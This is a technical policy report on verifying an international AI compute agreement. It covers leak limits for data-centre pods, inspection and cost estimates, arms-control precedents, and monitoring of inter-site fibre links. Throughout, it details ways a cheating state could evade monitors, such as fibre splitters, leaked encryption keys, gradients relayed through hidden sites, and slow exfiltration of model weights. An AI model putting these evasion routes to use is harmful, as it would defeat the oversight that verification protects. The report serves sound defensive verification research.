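| 10 million tokens of text or software | 20 megabytes | 9 hours |
| A small set of added parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model | 273 megabytes | 5 days |
| The whole model | 70 GB | 3.5 years |

The fourth row assumes low-rank adaptation with 1/256 as many numbers as the original model, at one byte each. A short description of a training method could also save a competitor months of research, so a file's size is a poor guide to its value.

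Secret inference is another concern. MIRI considers a few kilobits per second borderline useless for running one model across separate units. In Scher and Thiergart's example, sending the intermediate result for a single token would take 16 seconds. But if the whole model fits inside one unit, only its finished text has to leave. A 5 kb/s channel could carry about 310 tokens per second, enough to send out software or a research report written by a forbidden model. That rate would still be a tiny share of what a large cluster can produce.

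Periodically erasing the chips' memory could make longer secret projects harder by destroying any saved work. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes to fill all the working memory in a pod with random data and verify that nothing else remained. Built-in solid-state drives would take hours. An undeclared drive could preserve the hidden work, so inspectors would also have to look inside the servers.

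Leaks from separate units add up, just as the data rates of capped pods do. If each of 350 units leaked 5 kb/s, the 70 GB model could leave in less than four days instead of 3.5 years. But the prover would need a working channel in every unit, which would greatly increase the risk of discovery.

A limit of several kilobits per second would be far too high for the closed audit facility, where the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits to the verifier could matter. But the facility might need only three racks, so both sides could guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

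### Inspecting the hardware and estimating the cost

Some inspections cause little disruption. An inspector can switch on a transmitter inside an enclosure and measure how much of its signal gets out. To reveal tampering, the verifier can embed the electronics of its own devices in clear resin with reflective particles and record the random pattern the particles form. MIRI expects inspectors to be able to examine most of a data centre's pods at this level of disruption.

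Opening a server takes it out of service but can reveal undeclared drives. Inspectors can also X-ray a component and compare it with a known example, as manufacturers already do to find counterfeits. The most thorough method is to take hardware away and dismantle it completely. MIRI is unsure whether even this would favour the inspectors or a state that had carefully hidden a device. Fear of discovery might still deter the state, because it couldn't know what the inspectors were able to find.

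Random sampling is a weak way to look for a hidden exit, since the prover may need only one. If inspectors completely dismantle 10 of the 2,800 racks and never overlook a device, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one when 1 per cent of the racks contain a device, and about a 1 in 280 chance when only one rack does. Raising the 10 per cent chance to 95 per cent would require dismantling about 300 racks, worth $1.2 billion at $4 million each. Inspectors therefore need to check all the cables and install sensors on every unit, and use dismantling mainly as a deterrent.

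MIRI estimates that the parts for its defences would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per eight-rack unit. That is about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks, at $4 million each. The steel for one enclosure would cost only a few hundred dollars before fabrication. Most of the money would probably go on power filters and radio equipment for jamming and monitoring. The range is wide because manufacturers build the power filters to order, mostly by hand, whereas the lower estimate assumes mass production.

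For 350 units, the parts would cost about $12 million to $53 million. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and destroying ten racks in a single inspection could add another $40 million.

All these figures come from a three-week desk study without a prototype. Cankaya's later list of open problems includes demonstrating the jamming method on real hardware, developing filters and enclosures for mass production, and having specialists try to defeat the system. The study is a reasonable argument for building a prototype, but it is not evidence that the defences work together.

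### Experience from secure rooms and arms control

Governments already build rooms that prevent secret information from leaking out, which is practical evidence that shielding and filters work. However, Cankaya argues that existing standards are unsuitable for large numbers of AI clusters, because they aim for almost no leakage and rely on equipment made in small quantities. The people who use a secure room also normally want it to stay sealed, whereas a prover might deliberately damage a filter or leave an enclosure door slightly open.

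Arms control inspectors have worked with unwilling hosts before. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same at a site in Utah. The task was manageable because both sides could ignore smaller containers. Data-centre inspectors can't rule out objects by size in this way, because an object of almost any size could contain a storage device. A limit on data leakage would let them ignore signals below that limit, but it wouldn't give them a similar threshold for storage devices.

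The history of nuclear inspections is encouraging for declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, but those systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, so their record is limited evidence. An older system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the rules after Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections.

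Under some later agreements, inspectors can also visit certain non-nuclear sites, including ones next to nuclear facilities. Data-centre inspectors would need similar access to neighbouring buildings and cable ducts. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors receive tips from national intelligence agencies about secret facilities. Such tips could help reveal hidden exits too, especially ones that many people helped install.

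Independent assessments of MIRI's approach are scarce. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises a proposal under which states would destroy the data centres of a country that broke an AI agreement. Its author, who is not a verification expert, doubts that monitoring could be highly reliable, because of side channels and possible tampering with the monitors. A violator might also use millions of highly capable AI systems to search for weaknesses. And if detection took days, the violator could copy its models and research out of the data centres before anyone responded. These are doubts, not demonstrated attacks, but the last is a reason to question whether eventual discovery would be enough to deter a cheater.

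False alarms could weaken deterrence here, as they could in audits of recorded traffic. A reader of Cankaya's draft argues that a cheater could hide among an AI auditor's routine errors until the verifier learned to ignore them. Radio and sound sensors in a noisy data centre could have the same problem, so the trials Cankaya proposes running before an agreement takes effect would need to include these sensors.

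MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' full sensitivity secret, so that a cheater doesn't know how weak a signal must be to go undetected. This conflicts with Cankaya's requirement that both sides check that the sensors behave as specified. A prover has good reason to refuse a rival's device if it can't examine what the device can do, since the device might also be recording the prover's secrets. But if the prover can examine the device fully, it can practise evading detection on a copy.

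## Fast links between data centres

Some of the exits that inspectors find must carry a lot of data for legitimate reasons. When a company trains one model at two sites, each site has to send its gradients to the other throughout the run. A low-bandwidth link would prevent this even if the agreement allowed the training. The fibre between the sites also runs under roads and through buildings that neither the prover nor the verifier guards, where someone could copy the optical signal.

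Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) puts the capacity of one pair of fibres between its AI sites at 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). That is 6.4 million times the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed. A verifier who can't cap such a link has to find out what crosses it and whether the data reaches only the declared site.

### Training networks that span several sites

Companies spread training over several sites mainly because a single site can't get enough electricity or land. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a data centre near Atlanta that began operating in October 2025. The site connects directly to another in Wisconsin, more than 1,000 kilometres away, so that both can work on the same training job. Microsoft's dedicated network for these sites has 120,000 miles (about 193,000 kilometres) of fibre. The company laid some of the cables for this purpose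 and acquired others years earlier.

Google gives the same reason. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, write that training now needs more power and space than one data centre has. According to Google Cloud, Google can connect 134,000 of its AI chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites.

Google's cross-site training traffic travels over Jupiter, the network that also connects its chips to storage and other computers. A tap there would have to handle gradients as well as customers' answers. Cankaya estimated that recording north-south traffic would be cheap, assuming about 600 gigabits per second of text from 200,000 chips. One of Meta's fibre pairs can carry 85 times as much in each direction.

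The largest published capacities are higher still. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt cluster in several buildings and gives 16 to 48 petabits per second (Pb/s) as the capacity between a pair of regions. That would take roughly 310 to 940 fibre pairs at 51.2 Tb/s each. For comparison, the network linking Google's 134,000 chips can carry up to 47 Pb/s, though the two companies may count capacity differently.

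Smaller companies can buy similar technology. insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025) reports that Nvidia launched networking equipment for joining data centres across cities, countries and continents, with the cloud company CoreWeave among the first users.

In large training jobs, developers keep the heaviest exchanges within a server or among nearby servers. As Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, explain, they use data parallelism between distant groups of chips because it needs the least communication. The exchange has three steps:

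1. The chips in each group add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the group's total for one part of the model.
2. Each chip exchanges its part with the matching chips in the other groups.
3. The chips in each group share the combined results among themselves.

If each group is a whole site, the long link carries totals for the site, not the gradients of individual chips. This saves capacity but makes the traffic harder to audit.

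### One link from end to end

A gradient sent from site A to site B, 40 kilometres away, leaves a chip, passes through the switches in its building and reaches a router that collects traffic for other sites. A transceiver in the router turns the data into light. In Meta's network, the simpler transceivers reach about 3 or 10 kilometres. For longer distances, a *multiplexer* combines 64 wavelengths of light, each carrying 800 gigabits per second, on one fibre. A second fibre carries traffic in the other direction. At site B, equipment separates the wavelengths and converts the light back into data.

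Meta's design needs amplifier sites along routes longer than 150 kilometres, though its first AI links are shorter than that. With the same spacing, even a straight route between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Georgia would need at least seven amplifier sites. Inspectors would have to visit each one or treat it as untrusted.

Meta also uses optical switches that can move the light to a backup route. Inspectors would have to check both routes, and a similar switch could send the light to an undeclared building. Meta used to have separate equipment between its routers and the fibre. Moving that equipment's function into the routers' transceivers cut power use by 80 to 90 per cent but removed a convenient place for a verifier's tap.

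An operator may own the fibre, lease it or rent capacity on a network it shares with others. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes a global network that serves many customers and keeps their traffic separate. *AI is Ready. Network is Not!* (Ashrafi, Sugiyama and Fukumitsu, 2026) goes further, proposing neutral hubs where telecommunications companies and data-centre landlords would connect many AI sites under software control. The paper comes from 1Finity, which makes equipment for such links and reports steady throughput over 200 kilometres in its laboratory. A neutral hub would make verification difficult, because neither side would guard it and its software could change which sites it connected.

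### Comparing hashes at both ends

A reader of Cankaya's draft verification system suggested that an agreement could allow training across sites if inspectors monitored all of them and compared hashes. Whatever left one site would have to match what entered the other. The check could work as follows:

1. A recording device at site A divides the outgoing data into blocks of 1 megabyte and computes a hash of each.
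2. A device at site B divides the incoming data at the same points and does the same.
3. Both devices send their hashes and the times to the verifier, who compares the two lists.

| Where the hash appears | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| At A and B | B received the block unchanged |
| Only at A | The block was lost, altered or sent elsewhere |
| Only at B | The block came from another source or changed on the way |

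Switches change some header values along the route, so the devices should hash only the content. They also need a rule for packets that the sender resends after an error. The verifier must control both devices or be able to check their output, because a prover who controlled the device at B could copy A's list.

The hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes per megabyte, one direction of a 51.2 Tb/s fibre pair would produce about 18 terabytes (TB) of hashes a day. Computing them is more expensive. If each 400-gigabit stream needs its own programmable chip, monitoring both directions at both ends takes 512 chips per fibre pair. At Cankaya's cautious price of $5,000 per chip, that costs about $2.6 million. Monitoring a connection with 16 Pb/s in each direction would cost about $800 million, excluding optical parts. That is about 3 per cent of the estimated cost of Microsoft's Atlanta site, which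 the research organisation Epoch AI puts at $24.1 billion.

A complete match shows that B received everything A sent over the link and that nothing else entered B over it. This is strong evidence for condition 2, because it rules out sending the data to a third building instead of B. But if someone splits the light in a roadside cabinet, B still receives every block and the lists still match. A third building that read every block and promptly forwarded it would also go undetected, unless the verifier noticed the extra delay.

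### Encryption and leaked keys

Meta encrypts the links between its regional aggregation switches with MACsec. If only the equipment at the two ends has the keys, a spy who splits the fibre can't read the data. The encryption has to cover the whole distance, because if a switch at an intermediate hub decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, someone at the hub could read it.

Encryption of this kind protects the prover's data from outsiders, but it doesn't stop the prover from sharing that data. The prover owns the equipment at both ends and can give the keys to a third building that receives a copy of the light. If each of the 64 wavelengths uses a new 256-bit key every hour, a day's keys for one direction total only 49 kilobytes. Sending them would take 79 seconds at 5 kilobits per second, which is roughly the leakage that MIRI would tolerate. Those keys could decrypt up to 553 petabytes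 (PB) of copied data. The prover could also agree on the keys with the third building in advance.

A second layer of encryption could solve this problem. The prover would encrypt the data first, and a device belonging to the verifier would encrypt it again just before it left site A. A second verifier device would remove the outer layer at site B, so the verifier would handle only data that the prover had already encrypted. Data copied at the roadside would be useless in the prover's hidden building unless the prover had also extracted the verifier's keys.

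This arrangement would remove the need to guard the fibre between the two devices. But the verifier would need very fast encryption equipment and a way to protect it from tampering inside the prover's buildings. The prover would have to accept that a rival's equipment could cut off its training run. Inspectors would also need to check that nobody copied the data before it reached the outer layer of encryption.

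### A chain of three sites

Matching hashes and double encryption can show that data reached site B and that nobody could read a copy made on the way. Neither method restricts what B does with the data. Suppose sites A and B train a model together, and B also sends saved versions of it to a storage site, C, and answers questions from the public.

| Connection | What the verifier has to establish |
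|---|---|
| A to B | The hashes match, and inspectors have found all of B's other exits |
| B to C | The hashes match, the files are what B declared, and inspectors have found all of C's other exits |
| B to the public | A cap or an audited record limits what leaves |
| C to anywhere else | No such connection exists |

Now suppose C has a hidden fibre to a fourth site, D, which has 20,000 undeclared chips. A sends its gradients to B, which adds its own and sends the totals to C as if they were saved models. C passes them to D. The hashes match between A and B and between B and C, so D can take part in the training without causing a mismatch.

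The verifier can't use hashes to trace A's gradients through B, because adding numbers to the gradients changes every block and so changes its hash. An audit of the files that B sent to C might expose the false description. Otherwise, inspectors would have to find the hidden fibre at C.

The chain of links can end at a sealed site, which has no further exits, or at a public gateway that caps or records traffic. The verifier should treat a site in a country that refuses inspections as an undeclared endpoint, because the verifier doesn't know where the site's data goes next.

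Each added site makes the overall claim less certain. If inspectors are 95 per cent sure that any one site has no hidden exit, and the uncertainties are independent, they can be 86 per cent sure that three sites all have none, but only 54 per cent sure for twelve. They also have to monitor all the sites at the same time. Otherwise, site B could hold the data until the inspectors had left site C.

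### Recording random samples of the light

If an agreement has to allow training across sites, Cankaya suggests the same random sampling that Cankaya describes for links between pods inside a data centre. Every fibre gets a passive splitter, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen splitter at a time to a recorder. The prover can't find an unwatched fibre or predict which one the recorder will read next.

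Cankaya's example is a unit of 256 chips with 256 optical links of 400 gigabits per second each. Recording 0.01 per cent of their traffic would produce about 20 gigabits of data per second. The recording equipment would cost about $25,000, or 0.2 per cent of the unit's price. The prover would label each transfer with the job, the training step and the part of the model it belonged to, so that an auditor would know which part of the training to replay.

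For a long link, the saving in storage is essential. One direction of a 51.2 Tb/s fibre pair in constant use carries

51.2 × 10¹² ÷ 8 × 86,400 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁷ bytes per day

or 553 PB. The table compares full capture with 0.1 per cent sampling, using the price of hard drives in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for the Secure Gateway Device.

| Capacity in one direction | Full capture per day | 0.1% sample per day | Drives for one year of samples |
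|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tb/s | 553 PB | 0.553 PB | €3.6 million |
| 16 Pb/s | 173,000 PB | 173 PB | €1.1 billion |

Capturing all the traffic in one direction on a single fibre pair for a year would cost €3.6 billion. Sampling 0.1 per cent of it is affordable for a few pairs. For a connection of 16 Pb/s, the verifier would have to sample much less or delete the samples soon after taking them.

On a fibre with 64 wavelengths, a recorder could tune to one wavelength at a time and take 64 one-millisecond samples per second. Each sample would contain 100 megabytes, and together they would cover 0.1 per cent of the traffic. If 1 per cent of the traffic belonged to a forbidden training run, auditors who checked 300 random samples would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. But a thief could send a 1 TB model over the whole fibre in 0.16 seconds. Only about 10 of the day's 5.5 million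 samples would then contain part of the model, and auditors who checked 300 at random would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of choosing one of them.

Checking a sample could take far more work than recording it. Because the long link carries totals for a whole site, an auditor may have to repeat the work of every chip there to reproduce one sample. If site A has 100,000 chips and a step takes 10 seconds, repeating it on 100 similar chips would take about 2.8 hours, and checking 300 samples from different steps would take about 35 days. The auditor could instead check one pod's contribution and then check that the contributions were added correctly, but this would require records from inside the site.

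Sampling is much cheaper if the verifier only compares hashes from the two ends. The recorders at A and B would have to sample the same wavelength at the same moment, allowing for the light's travel time, on a schedule kept secret from the prover. The comparison would show that the sampled data arrived but, like full hash matching, couldn't detect copying.

The optical parts also need further work. Cankaya's calculations of how much light a recorder needs are for links within a data centre. Links beyond about 2 kilometres may use more complex transceivers, which Patel and Nishball priced in 2024 at more than ten times the cost of short-range ones. A sampler would need only a few of them, so their price matters less than whether the long link has enough light to divert some to the sampler.

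### Searching the fibre for splices

Inspectors could also test the fibre for signs that someone has attached a splitter. A simple loss test compares how much light enters the fibre with how much comes out. The table uses Cankaya's figures for splices, connectors and imperfections in splitters, and the splitter rows include two splices.

| Change to the fibre | Added loss in decibels (dB) |
|---|---|
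| One good splice | 0.05 |
| One connector | 0.35 |
| Splitter that diverts 1% of the light | 0.14 to 0.34 |
| Splitter that diverts 10% | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| Splitter that diverts half | 3.1 to 3.3 |

A 40-kilometre fibre typically loses about 8 dB even when nobody has tapped it. Inspectors would easily notice a splitter that took half the light, but one that took 1 per cent could cause less loss than an ordinary connector. Whoever was tapping the fibre could amplify that 1 per cent and perhaps recover the data. Legitimate repairs and ageing equipment can cause similar changes, so inspectors would need an earlier measurement of the same fibre for comparison. An average for the whole network would be a poor substitute, because received power varies widely between links in Meta's measurements, which Cankaya cites.

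A reflectometer gives better evidence because it shows where the light is lost. A 100-nanosecond pulse can locate a fault to within about 10 metres. If a new loss appeared 17.3 kilometres from site A, inspectors would know which cabinet to open. The test would also show whether the fibre ended early at an undeclared building.

A prover could get around this test by turning up the power at an amplifier site to make up for the light a splitter removed. A prover who knew the wavelength of the test pulse could also let that wavelength through and divert others. Amplifiers usually block light travelling backwards, so inspectors have to test each section of a long route separately.

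Continuous fibre monitoring could therefore expose a crude tap or an outsider's tampering, and it would make a tap harder for a careful prover to hide. But a clean result is weak evidence that nobody has copied the light. A second layer of encryption, controlled by the verifier, would protect the link better, because a copy would be unreadable even if monitoring missed the splitter.

### Whether to allow training across sites

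The simplest rule would be to ban fast links between data centres. The reader who suggested matching hashes initially thought that Cankaya's system would require a ban, because the verifier couldn't otherwise be sure that data wasn't reaching unmonitored chips. Under a ban, inspectors could remove the fast transceivers and cap the remaining connections. Operators could still move a finished model between sites as a file with a registered hash. But a ban would leave expensive networks partly idle and put operators without a large site at a disadvantage.

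Allowing training among monitored sites would avoid those drawbacks, but only if inspectors could cover every site. Buildings on one campus would be easier to cover. If the fibres between them crossed only guarded land, inspectors could draw a single perimeter around the campus and treat the links as internal. This might work for some of Meta's 3-kilometre links, but it would not work for a route across several US states.

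Cankaya considers training across sites an edge case and expects that single clusters will probably grow large enough to make it unnecessary for *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training. Single sites have grown quickly. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that no data-centre building had room for a new 150-megawatt cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site now has 636 megawatts for computing equipment and the equivalent of 769,000 H100s.

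Yet Microsoft has connected this very large site to others. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, says in Microsoft's account that training the newest models takes several data centres. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) likewise says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Google is planning for the same problem, and NVIDIA, which sells the equipment, calls training across data centres essential. Companies may use these networks partly for storage and inference, but construction so far doesn't suggest that larger sites are making training across sites unnecessary.

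The forecast could still come true under an agreement that limited training. At the 40 per cent efficiency that Patel and Nishball reported for H100s, the Atlanta site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. If the agreement limited runs to 10²⁶ operations, or even ten times that, no permitted run would need a second site of that size. A ban on petabit links would then have little effect on the largest developers, and the verifier would not have to monitor such links. Monitored links would matter more if the agreement allowed much larger runs or if one party had only small sites.
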